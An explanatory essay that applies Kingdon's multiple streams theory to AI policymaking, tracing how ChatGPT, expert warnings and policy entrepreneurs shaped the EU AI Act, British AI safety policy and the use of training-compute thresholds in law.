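# Policy Windows and Policy Entrepreneurs: How AI Research Reaches Law

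## Kingdon's theory of how proposals become policy

The multiple streams framework is a theory of how governments take up some proposals and pass over others. The American political scientist John Kingdon set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon argued that a proposal has a real chance only when, at the same time, officials recognise a problem, specialists have a developed solution ready, and the political situation favours action. Such moments are short, and they pass without result unless someone connects the problem, the solution and the politics. Political scientists have since applied the theory to hundreds of cases, as Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer note in *Travelling Far and Wide* (2022).

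Kingdon's theory may help explain which AI policy proposals become law. Researchers have proposed many rules for advanced AI, and legislators have adopted a few of them. Legislators have enacted compute thresholds, which place legal duties on a model or its developer when training uses more than a set amount of computation. They have mostly not enacted licensing, which would require companies to get government permission before training or releasing certain models, although many people proposed it. The merits of the two ideas do not obviously explain the difference. The theory suggests also looking at timing, preparation, and the people who brought each idea to officials.

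### The garbage can model

Kingdon started from the garbage can model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe decision-making in universities and other complex organisations. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, credits Kingdon with bringing the model into political science.

Cohen, March and Olsen thought that in many organisations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing arrive separately and for unrelated reasons. For example, a university committee might meet because a meeting is scheduled. One member has wanted a new computer centre for years, another worries about falling enrolment, and a colleague who would have objected to the expense is away that week. The committee may well approve the computer centre as a remedy for falling enrolment, without anyone having searched for the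 best way to attract students. In the textbook version of a decision, the members would have noticed the problem first, then listed the options, compared them and picked the best.

The model suits organisations whose members lack settled preferences, do not fully understand how the whole process works, and come and go while a decision is under way. Kingdon thought this described the federal government fairly well. Officials are also short of time and handle far more subjects than they can think through. They often work out what they want only as a policy process goes on, which leaves room for advocates to influence them. Politicians may have no view on a particular regulation but still be certain that they want to stay in office. Advocates are not necessarily more rational than officials. As Herweg and colleagues point out, an advocate may have come across a proposal by chance and pushed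 it for career reasons.

The theory also assumes ambiguity: people can think about the same circumstances in several ways. More information can reduce uncertainty, but not ambiguity. For example, no amount of data on Covid-19 can settle whether the pandemic was a matter of public health, civil rights or economic policy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) give the example of tobacco, which people have understood over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a harmful product that adults are free to use, a harmful product that government should regulate, and part of an epidemic. Each reading favors a different policy, so persuading officials to accept one reading is a large part of persuading them to accept the policy that goes with it.

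### Kingdon's study

Between 1976 and 1979 Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport. He also used 23 case studies, government documents, party platforms, press coverage and public opinion data, according to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to the book.

Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects on their way to an authoritative decision. He also distinguished agenda setting, which narrows the range of subjects, from alternative specification, which narrows the range of responses to a given subject.

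Kingdon found that a visible cluster of people, including the president and prominent members of Congress, sets the agenda, while a hidden cluster of specialists has more effect on the alternatives. The administration (the president, presidential staff and political appointees) came up as important in 94 per cent of the interviews, more than any other group, and the mass media in only 26 per cent. Interest groups came up often, though they blocked change more than they promoted new subjects. The hidden cluster includes career civil servants, congressional staff, and academics, researchers and consultants. Those last three groups affected the alternatives more than the agenda, and the long-term direction of policy more than its short-term results.

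The percentages measure what insiders considered important, not actual influence, and the insiders worked in two fields in one country in the late 1970s. Still, the finding suggests that researchers are more likely to shape what a law contains than to make legislators want one.

Kingdon's interviews did not fit the model of comprehensive rational choice, because participants rarely defined their goals precisely and often advocated solutions before they had identified problems. Incrementalism, the view that policy changes by small steps, described how specialists develop proposals but not changes in the agenda, which were often sudden and large. Kingdon therefore adapted the garbage can model and described three streams (problems, policies and politics) that run through government largely independently of one another.

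### The problem stream

In the problem stream, a condition becomes a problem only when people believe somebody should do something about it. A society can put up with a bad condition for decades.

Officials learn about conditions in several ways. They watch indicators, such as costs, disease rates or unemployment, and notice when a figure worsens. A focusing event, a sudden event such as a crash or a disaster, draws the attention of the public and officials at the same time. Officials also receive feedback on existing programmes, such as complaints or evidence that a programme is not working as its designers expected.

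None of this automatically turns a condition into a problem. People judge conditions against their values and against how other groups or countries are doing, and the category they put a condition in can decide what counts as a remedy. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) gives the example of access to transport for disabled people. If officials define it as a transport problem, special vans are enough, but if they define it as a civil rights problem, they must rebuild buses and underground stations to give everyone equal access, which costs far more.

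### The policy stream

Meanwhile, specialists work on solutions whether or not anyone has asked for them. They float ideas, criticise them, revise them and float them again, in what Kingdon called a "primeval soup". New policies mostly recombine familiar elements. Advocates give speeches, publish papers, testify at hearings and talk to colleagues for years before a proposal gets serious consideration, because specialists and officials have to get used to an idea before they can adopt it. Kingdon called this process "softening up".

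Most ideas do not make it. Kingdon gave criteria that separate the survivors from the rest:

- **Technical feasibility.** Specialists must believe that the proposal would work if somebody tried to carry it out.
- **Value acceptability.** It must be compatible with the values of the specialist community.
- **Tolerable cost.** Government must be able to afford it.
- **Public acquiescence.** Specialists must expect the public to go along with it, which is a weaker condition than public enthusiasm.
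- **Receptive politicians.** There must be a reasonable prospect that elected officials will support it.

Feasibility and values concern the proposal itself and the people who work on it. The remaining criteria are specialists' early forecasts of how outsiders will react. Specialists may therefore drop a proposal before any politician has seen it, because they guess that it has no political chance. They may guess wrongly, or the political situation may change afterward. The policy stream produces a short list of proposals that specialists regard as workable, sometimes just one.

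### The politics stream

The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, shifts in the membership of Congress, pressure from interest groups, and the national mood, by which Kingdon meant public opinion as officials perceive it. These develop independently of work on proposals, so an election takes place whether or not anyone has finished one.

Politicians in the political stream reach agreement by bargaining, giving support in return for concessions, whereas specialists in the policy stream try to persuade one another that an idea is sound. Turnover in key posts is one of the strongest forces on the agenda, because a new minister or committee chair may welcome a subject that their predecessor refused to discuss. The political stream shapes how willing officials are at a given time to act on a given kind of proposal.

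### Windows, coupling and spillover

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of being taken up. It can open in the problem stream, when an indicator worsens sharply or a crisis draws attention, or in the politics stream, when a government changes or the national mood swings. Herweg and colleagues state explicitly that it cannot open in the policy stream, so a research paper does not open a window, however good it is.

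Some windows are predictable. Elections and budgets follow a calendar, and a law that expires on a fixed date forces legislators to return to its subject. Other windows, such as those opened by disasters, are unpredictable. Both kinds close quickly. Participants may feel that they have dealt with the matter, they may fail to get action and give up, or the event that opened the window may fade from view. Preparation is therefore central to the theory. If specialists need years to develop a proposal and get others used to it, and a window lasts for months, they have to start before it opens.

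Coupling means joining a proposal to a problem and a political opportunity. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, uses Nikolaos Zahariadis's terms for the two directions it can take. In consequential coupling, an advocate attaches a finished solution to a situation that policymakers already regard as a problem. In doctrinal coupling, the political opportunity, often a new government, comes first, and the advocate presents a favourite proposal as suited to it.

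Writers on the theory differ on the order of events. Perry and Uuk describe entrepreneurs as coupling the streams "to open up a policy window", whereas Herweg and colleagues say the window opens first and someone then couples the streams. If coupling opens windows, advocates get credit for creating their own opportunities, but if a crisis or an election opens them, advocates can only use the opportunity, and their skill lies largely in being ready for it. Kingdon's account of how windows open supports the second reading.

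Success in one area can also make success in a neighbouring area more likely, which Kingdon called spillover. Politicians who have succeeded with an approach look for other places to use it, and opponents can no longer cite the old policy as a precedent. For example, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and by the end of 1980 it had also loosened federal control of trucking and the railways.

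### Policy entrepreneurs and problem brokers

Policy entrepreneurs do the coupling. They invest time, energy, reputation or money to get a proposal adopted, and they can work inside or outside government. Kingdon calls them "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They also act as brokers, introducing people to each other, negotiating, and finding a version of the proposal that enough participants can accept. They keep the proposal ready while they wait for a policy window. The theory makes them essential by definition, so evidence is needed to establish how much they actually achieve.

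Kingdon's entrepreneurs promote particular proposals, so the category leaves out people who raise an alarm without recommending a remedy. *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker* (Knaggård, 2015) adds these people to the theory as problem brokers, who frame a condition as a public problem and work to make policymakers accept that frame. An example is an epidemiologist who spends years persuading ministers that air pollution kills but has no view on whether to tax diesel or ban it. The same person often plays both roles, but the distinction matters because the frame limits which proposals an entrepreneur can later attach to the problem. If ministers believe the danger comes from diesel engines, it will be hard to convince them that a subsidy for home insulation is the answer.

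### From the agenda to a binding decision

Kingdon's original theory covers only agenda setting. It explains why officials take a proposal seriously, but many such proposals never become law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reserves the term "adoption" for the stage at which government chooses one idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy.

To cover that stage, *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) introduced a second coupling process. When a proposal gets onto the decision agenda, a decision window opens, and someone has to assemble a majority for a specific text. The policy entrepreneur usually cannot do this, because it takes an elected leader, such as the responsible minister, whom this branch of the literature calls a political entrepreneur. Such a leader can offer concessions, combine the proposal with others in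 a package deal, or present it selectively to different audiences. A proposal that came through the agenda window intact may still lose much of its content at this stage, or fail altogether.

In the 2015 article, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer derived falsifiable hypotheses for parliamentary systems, partly in reply to critics who doubted that the theory could be tested. Others have applied the theory to Latin America and the European Union. It needs more adjustment for autocracies. Where the state censors the press, problem brokers are unlikely to reach the leader through public debate, so the successful ones tend to be officials or members of the leader's circle. A government that controls the media can even ignore a major disaster that would very likely open a policy window in a democracy. Herweg and colleagues also expect bureaucrats in such systems to report a natural disaster more readily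 than a failed government policy, for which they might be punished.

### An example: the Reagan budget of 1981

Kingdon added later cases to the second edition of his book. One of them, the budget that Ronald Reagan got through Congress in his first year as president, illustrates most parts of his theory.

The problem stream had been active for years. Published indicators showed economic stagnation, inflation and federal deficits, so no single disaster was needed to draw attention to them. These problems were open to interpretation. High inflation with slow growth could have been used to argue for wage and price controls, which President Nixon had tried a decade earlier. Conservatives instead framed these problems as the result of too much government.

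In the policy stream, conservative think tanks had spent those years developing proposals. This was the softening up, so the incoming administration did not have to design a programme from nothing. The proposals also did well on the cost criterion, because they promised to save money when budget pressure was reducing interest in anything expensive.

The politics stream then changed in November 1980, when Reagan won the presidency and his party took the Senate. This sharp conservative turn opened the policy window. The result was not predictable, even though the election was scheduled. David Stockman, a young congressman who became Reagan's budget director, was the policy entrepreneur who joined the available proposals to the economic complaints and the new president's mandate. This was mostly doctrinal coupling, because the political change came first and the proposals suited the new government's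 programme.

The decision depended on a procedure called reconciliation, which let Congress hold a single vote for or against the whole spending package. Taken alone, each spending cut would have faced the defenders of the programme it affected. Reagan signed the package in August 1981, seven months after he took office. In the later vocabulary, combining the cuts in one vote is decision coupling through a package deal. Spillover is harder to find in the case, though later Congresses used reconciliation again for large tax and health measures.

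Kingdon contrasted this with a failure, Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993. Two of the streams were ready, because officials recognised the problem and the new administration had made reform a priority, but specialists had not settled on a broadly supported proposal. Health care reached the governmental agenda but struggled to get further. Even a successful coupling does not guarantee that the law will solve the problem that prompted it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 grew out of popular anger about taxes, to which Senator Bill Bradley and others attached plans for simplification and equity that they had developed over several years. The law only partly addressed that anger.

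### What research uptake means

Research uptake is officials' use of research. The standard classification, usually credited to the sociologist Carol Weiss, distinguishes instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

Research use is instrumental when a finding or proposal directly shapes a decision, as when a regulator takes an exposure limit from a toxicological study and puts it in a rule. It is conceptual when research changes how officials understand a subject, perhaps over many years. A minister may come to think of addiction as an illness, for example, without ever having read the work that established the idea. Use is symbolic when officials cite a study to support a decision they have already made and would have made without it.

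A citation in a government document is compatible with all of these, so establishing uptake takes other evidence. Matching text is the most direct. It is strong evidence when the match is odd or specific, such as an unusual number or a peculiarly worded definition, and weak when anybody in the field would write the same phrase. Even a close match can mislead if the researchers and the drafters both copied from an earlier source.

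Drafters' accounts can reveal conceptual use, which leaves little trace in a text, but the people giving such accounts have an interest in the answer. Researchers and their funders like to claim influence, and officials like to appear well informed. Timing is mainly useful for ruling out causes. A paper that appeared after officials had settled on a rule did not cause it, though it may have helped to defend it. Movement of staff, as when a researcher takes a job in the office that drafts the rule, shows that ideas had a way to reach the drafters, but not which ideas did. A convincing case needs several of these kinds of evidence. Even then, studies of uptake will tend to overstate instrumental use and understate conceptual use, because borrowed wording is easier to find in the record than a change of mind.

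Kingdon also found it futile to trace an idea back to its author, because ideas come from many sources and every origin has an earlier one behind it. He thought it more productive to ask why an idea that had been around for some time caught on when it did, and with whom.

### Applying the theory to AI risk

In May 2019, Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk proposed a new field for people concerned with AI risk, "AI policymaking strategy", which would analyse the policymaking process and draw conclusions for policy design and advocacy. They argued that the existing literature discussed which policies would reduce catastrophic risk but contained little about how governments make policies. They drew on theories including the multiple streams framework.

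Perry and Uuk worried that the policy process changes the proposals that go into it. Their example was an existing proposal for a limited AI that would monitor the world to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They asked whether a legislature would pass a bill to create this surveillance system, whether the system would still do its job after the legislature and the executive had modified it, and whether its mission would expand over time. A researcher who asks only whether the system would reduce risk misses these questions.

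They drew on the problem stream to suggest that the field compile a list of politically salient indicators, such as the rate of technical progress or the spread of autonomous weapons. They also argued that the order of proposals matters. A measure that requires little political capital, such as an advisory body, might come first if it makes later measures easier to pass.

Perry and Uuk base their most specific claim on the work of Theodore Lowi, a political scientist who classified policies by what they do to people and held that each type produces its own kind of conflict. "Policy creates politics," as they put it. A basic income, which some propose as a response to unemployment caused by AI, would move large sums between social classes and set off a national fight. AI safety standards are a form of regulation, which seldom interests the general public, so they expected the struggle over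 standards to stay largely among regulators, experts and business. Perry and Uuk did not test this argument on actual AI legislation, of which there was little at the time. The argument also assumes that the public pays little attention to AI, which was a fair assumption in the spring of 2019.

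## How ChatGPT put AI on the government agenda

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Within about a year of the release, the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and EU negotiators had agreed on duties for the most capable models. Perry and Uuk had assumed that the public was not paying attention, which was no longer true. But governments had been writing about AI for years before ChatGPT, and some already had draft rules, so its effect depends on what officials were already doing.

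### American policy documents before ChatGPT

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, used Kingdon's framework to study how the American federal government viewed AI. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he analysed 63 documents that federal bodies published between January 2016 and December 2020. The government had selected them as key strategic documents for AI.gov. Most came from the executive branch, and they included strategies, technical reports, budget papers and requests for information. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs across about 2,300 pages, recording the problems, solutions, focusing events and indicators in each paragraph. He did all the coding himself, so there is no second coder's judgement to compare with his.

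Schiff sorted the events and indicators into two groups. "Traditional" ones concerned the economy, military competition and technical progress, such as an AI system beating a champion at a board game. "Transformative" ones concerned social and ethical harm, such as scandals, disasters and protests. He found at least one traditional focusing event in 40 documents and at least one transformative event in only 10. At least one traditional indicator appeared in 31 documents, and at least one transformative indicator in 13. Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events and 84 per cent of the indicators were traditional. By then the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but Schiff found very few of these incidents in the documents.

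He counted expert warnings as traditional, so the 96 per cent is not purely economic and geopolitical. This probably matters little, because he found hardly any trace of the best-known warnings, by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

Schiff found that 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, almost as many as discussed innovation (59) and far more than discussed geopolitics (37). However, general statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. Schiff suggests that two of Kingdon's criteria for survival in the policy stream may explain this. Privacy did relatively well because engineers seemed able to offer technical fixes, whereas measures against inequality may have clashed with American policymakers' values. Agencies thus accepted that AI raised ethical questions but did not treat any event as a reason to act on them soon. Schiff did not study hearings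 or lobbying, so members of Congress may have felt more urgency than the documents show. He wrote that the policy window was "not yet closed" in an article accepted on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT's release.

### The EU's draft rules on general-purpose AI

The European Union had gone further and was already negotiating a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would face strict requirements. The draft had no rules for systems without a single intended use, such as one that can translate, answer questions and write code. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that general-purpose models were added later, at the proposal of the Council and the Parliament.

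The Council of the EU, in which the governments of the member states negotiate, changed its position on general-purpose AI systems within six months. Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency in late 2021, drafted an Article 52a that left these systems outside the law unless someone used them in a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). In May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed deleting Article 52a and imposing some of the Act's duties on general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The stated reason was to share responsibility fairly along the chain of companies that build and use AI. The French definition, in a text of the Council of the EU (2022), covered systems that their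 provider intends for "generally applicable functions", including question answering and translation.

Member states agreed on the Council's position on 18 November 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. ChatGPT was released twelve days later. Ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December, with a separate title on general-purpose AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of European employers, had already criticised the general direction of the text on 30 November, the day ChatGPT came out. It complained that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

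The Council had put both the category of general-purpose AI and a set of duties into its text of the Act before anyone outside OpenAI could have reacted to ChatGPT. A common account dates the change later. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act, above all the addition of general-purpose AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), credits the European Parliament with adding references to general-purpose systems in June 2023.

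The changes after the release were still substantial. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for specific obligations on foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for their own products. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the Parliament also changed the definition. The Council's version depended on what the provider intended a system to do, whereas the Parliament's covered any system adaptable to a wide range of uses for which it was not specifically designed. Negotiators later added a stricter tier for models that might pose systemic risk, which they defined at first by the computation used in training. ChatGPT may well explain these later steps. In Kingdon's terms, specialists already had a partly developed solution in the policy stream, and the sudden attention made a stronger version possible.

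### A focusing event without a disaster

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" fairly loosely. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defined it more strictly as an event that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. Schiff notes that Birkland also expects the harm to be limited to a particular place. Schiff relaxed the definition for his study because the events officials mention in connection with AI are often less distinct and less local than Birkland's definition requires.

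An oil tanker running aground meets every one of these conditions. ChatGPT meets some of them:

- **Sudden.** It was sudden for the public, though specialists had been working with similar language models for years.
- **Rare.** Companies release software every day, but by Ritchie and colleagues' account no app in history had grown as fast.
- **Known to everyone at once.** Here ChatGPT fits best. A minister could try it on the same afternoon as a schoolteacher, and neither needed an expert to explain what it could do.
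- **Limited to one place.** It was not, since people used it all over the world.
- **Harmful, or revealing possible greater harm.** The launch was not a disaster. Whether it revealed a greater danger depended on what people believed about the systems that would follow.

The launch also differs from a disaster because a company chose its timing. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, treats the launch as both a focusing event and a "media event", the media scholars Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz's term for a carefully staged occasion that draws and coordinates public attention. OpenAI's partner Microsoft then kept attention high by building ChatGPT's functions into widely used products. "Carefully staged" may be too strong, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Still, unlike an earthquake, ChatGPT had an owner with a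 commercial interest in how people interpreted it.

ChatGPT drew attention to AI without a disaster to settle what the problem was. After an oil spill, people argue about remedies but agree that there is oil in the water. Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh describes a variety of worries about AI in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), including students cheating on assignments, a lawyer who submitted a brief full of invented cases, fears of mass job losses, the Hollywood writers' strike, and warnings of human extinction. The release by itself gave governments no reason to put extinction first. A government that worried mainly about cheating would have turned to its education ministry, and one that worried about scriptwriters would have turned to labour or copyright law.

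### Does public attention reach legislators?

If ChatGPT affected policy by exciting the public, public attention must somehow reach policymakers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this link with data from before ChatGPT's release. He collected 4.9 million messages with the hashtag #AI from Twitter (now X), 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keyword lists to identify which messages discussed AI in terms of innovation, ethics or international competition.

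Schiff first compared the groups two at a time. He regressed the weekly number of congressional tweets about AI on the number from the public in the same week. Two unrelated series of weekly counts can easily appear to move together, because counts drift over time and each week tends to resemble the one before. To deal with this, he modelled the errors with ARIMA. His main specification uses changes from week to week and lets part of one week's random shock carry over to the next.

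When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, congressional tweeting about AI was 22 per cent above its baseline, which amounts to only about 1.5 extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The effect of congressional tweeting on public tweeting was only 2 per cent. Coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a 13 per cent rise in congressional tweeting.

The results differed by subject:

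| Subject of the tweets | Rise in congressional tweets when public tweets rise by one standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff had expected the public to have particular influence on ethics, because ordinary people bear many of the risks. He found no significant effect there, but the estimate is positive and imprecise, so a modest influence remains possible.

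He then used vector autoregression, which predicts each of the three series from the previous two weeks of all three, and got similar results. Public attention explained about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention to AI, while congressional attention had no such effect on public attention.

Schiff warns against reading these results as proof of cause and effect, because an outside event could prompt the public and Congress to tweet about AI in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the public, and many probably work in technology. He cites a 2019 study by Barberá and colleagues that covered 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. All of Schiff's data come from a period when few voters thought about AI.

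Between 2017 and 2019, the share of congressional AI tweets that concerned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the share among the public rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Members of Congress must have picked up most of their interest in ethics from someone other than the public, such as academics, campaign groups or journalists.

There is some evidence of the same thing in Sweden, both before and after ChatGPT's release. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate while politicians were relatively silent, and that the debate had become more substantive and more concerned with risk in recent years. Opinion pages overrepresent people who like to write articles, so the study may understate what politicians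 were doing elsewhere. Still, both studies suggest that public interest can make legislators notice AI, while experts have more influence over which dangers legislators see in it.

### How attention became concern about safety

In the spring of 2023 several groups of experts tried to persuade governments that the main problem was the safety of the most advanced models. The first big attempt came in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, British computer scientist Stuart Russell and British technology investor Ian Hogarth. They asked AI developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They also asked policymakers for new regulatory authorities, certification of AI systems and liability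 for the harm that AI causes. This made them both problem brokers and policy entrepreneurs.

The pause did not happen, but the letter soon came up in the UK Parliament. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Conservative MP Damian Collins referred to it in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Collins may have held this view before the letter was published.

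Geoffrey Hinton then resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and said that he partly regretted his life's work. In 2012, his research group had built the image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers of the promise of deep learning, so it was hard to dismiss him as someone who did not understand the technology. His resignation also removed the suspicion that he was advertising his employer's products.

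On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to a Senate committee. The statement contained no remedy, so people who disagreed about pauses, licences and liability could all sign it.

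This is almost a pure case of what Knaggård calls problem brokering. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helped to persuade people. As with access to transport for disabled people, the way a problem is categorised affects which remedies governments consider. Governments deal with nuclear weapons through security agencies, technical inspection and diplomacy, none of which they would normally use against cheating in schools.

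Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the sentence in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. This proves only that the statement reached her speechwriters and that they found it useful. More broadly, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil write that the debate about existential risk, once confined to experts and science fiction, moved to the forefront of public discussion.

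The effect of these warnings is difficult to separate from that of the technology. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the first letter, and more people were using chatbots every week. The British case helps somewhat to separate the two, because the government published its position four months after ChatGPT came out and changed it within weeks of the second statement.

### From light touch to Bletchley Park

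Before ChatGPT, British policy was to leave AI to existing regulators. A House of Lords committee had considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". Near the end of its 2021 national strategy, the government proposed some work on catastrophic risks. In a July 2022 policy paper, it told regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology.

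Rishi Sunak became prime minister a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. His government published a white paper in March 2023, four months after the release. ChatGPT had changed what ministers wrote about AI, but they largely kept this approach. They recognised that foundation models might transform the economy, but thought it "premature" to regulate them. They also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose initial purpose was largely economic: to give Britain its own capabilities and encourage wide adoption of safe and reliable models. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, called the white paper "toothless exhortation".

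The government moved much faster after that. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June. He also redirected the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth had signed the March letter and written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". The taskforce was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and then became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and was the first government body of its kind.

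The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The organisers limited it to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains. China attended, despite objections from some Conservatives, and joined the United States and the EU in endorsing a declaration that drew attention to the risks of frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, and the participants commissioned a regular scientific report and planned further summits. Biden issued his executive order at the same time, requiring developers to report the training of very large models.

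Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the British government's change of approach to ideas. She finds that the release of generative AI models led to widespread fear of an existential threat, and that the government was responding to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. No accident had taken place. In her view, the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct form of power.

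The dates fit Cheung's argument, but politics probably contributed as much as fear. Sunak needed economic growth and a role for Britain outside the EU, and he said he wanted the country to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". A summit offered him that role without a new law. The same Lords committee that thought superintelligence a distraction had already suggested a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. As in Kingdon's theory, a solution had been available for years before a problem and a willing politician appeared, though the summit's subject changed from ethics to catastrophic risk.

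AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* criticised the emphasis on hypothetical dangers and pointed out that attention gives power to those who receive it. The objection has some merit, because by focusing on the most advanced models, the government made the people who study or build them its natural advisers and made people who study discrimination or surveillance less relevant.

The change in British policy was also limited. Ritchie and colleagues write that from 2022 to 2024 concern about catastrophe grew but the government kept a hands-off approach to regulation. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said both that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Ritchie and colleagues are largely describing something different from Cheung. The government gained a new institution, a new diplomatic role and a new account of the danger,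 but it placed no new legal duties on developers. In Kingdon's terms, AI safety had reached the governmental agenda, while a law on frontier models had not reached the decision agenda. In February 2024 ministers wrote that they expected every country to want mandatory rules for highly capable models "in time", but they still did not propose any.

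## Compute thresholds: from research papers to law

Unlike Britain, the United States and the European Union placed new legal duties on AI developers, and both used compute thresholds to decide which models to cover. AI researchers had measured training compute for years for their own purposes. The best-known proposals to use it in law date from the spring and summer of 2023, and by the end of October an executive order included a compute threshold.

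### What training compute measures

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), a common way for computers to do arithmetic with fractions, so people usually count compute in FLOP.

Compute here means the total number of calculations, not their speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare it to the distance a car has travelled. News reports often confuse the two. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), for example, describes the American threshold as 100 septillion calculations "each second", a speed far beyond any existing computer.

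In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the Nvidia A100 as an example, a chip that many developers have used for training. It can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would take about five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about a year to reach the US threshold of 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

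Developers can estimate the total before they start, using a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number used per token.

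Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one. By the same formula, the model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training, and would have needed about 41 trillion to pass the American one.

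Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they achieved. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers give examples of both methods, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the guidelines give 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. For a model that used 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, they give 6.5 × 10^23. The hardware method is useful for enforcement because regulators could check a developer's figure against a cloud company's records without learning how the model works.

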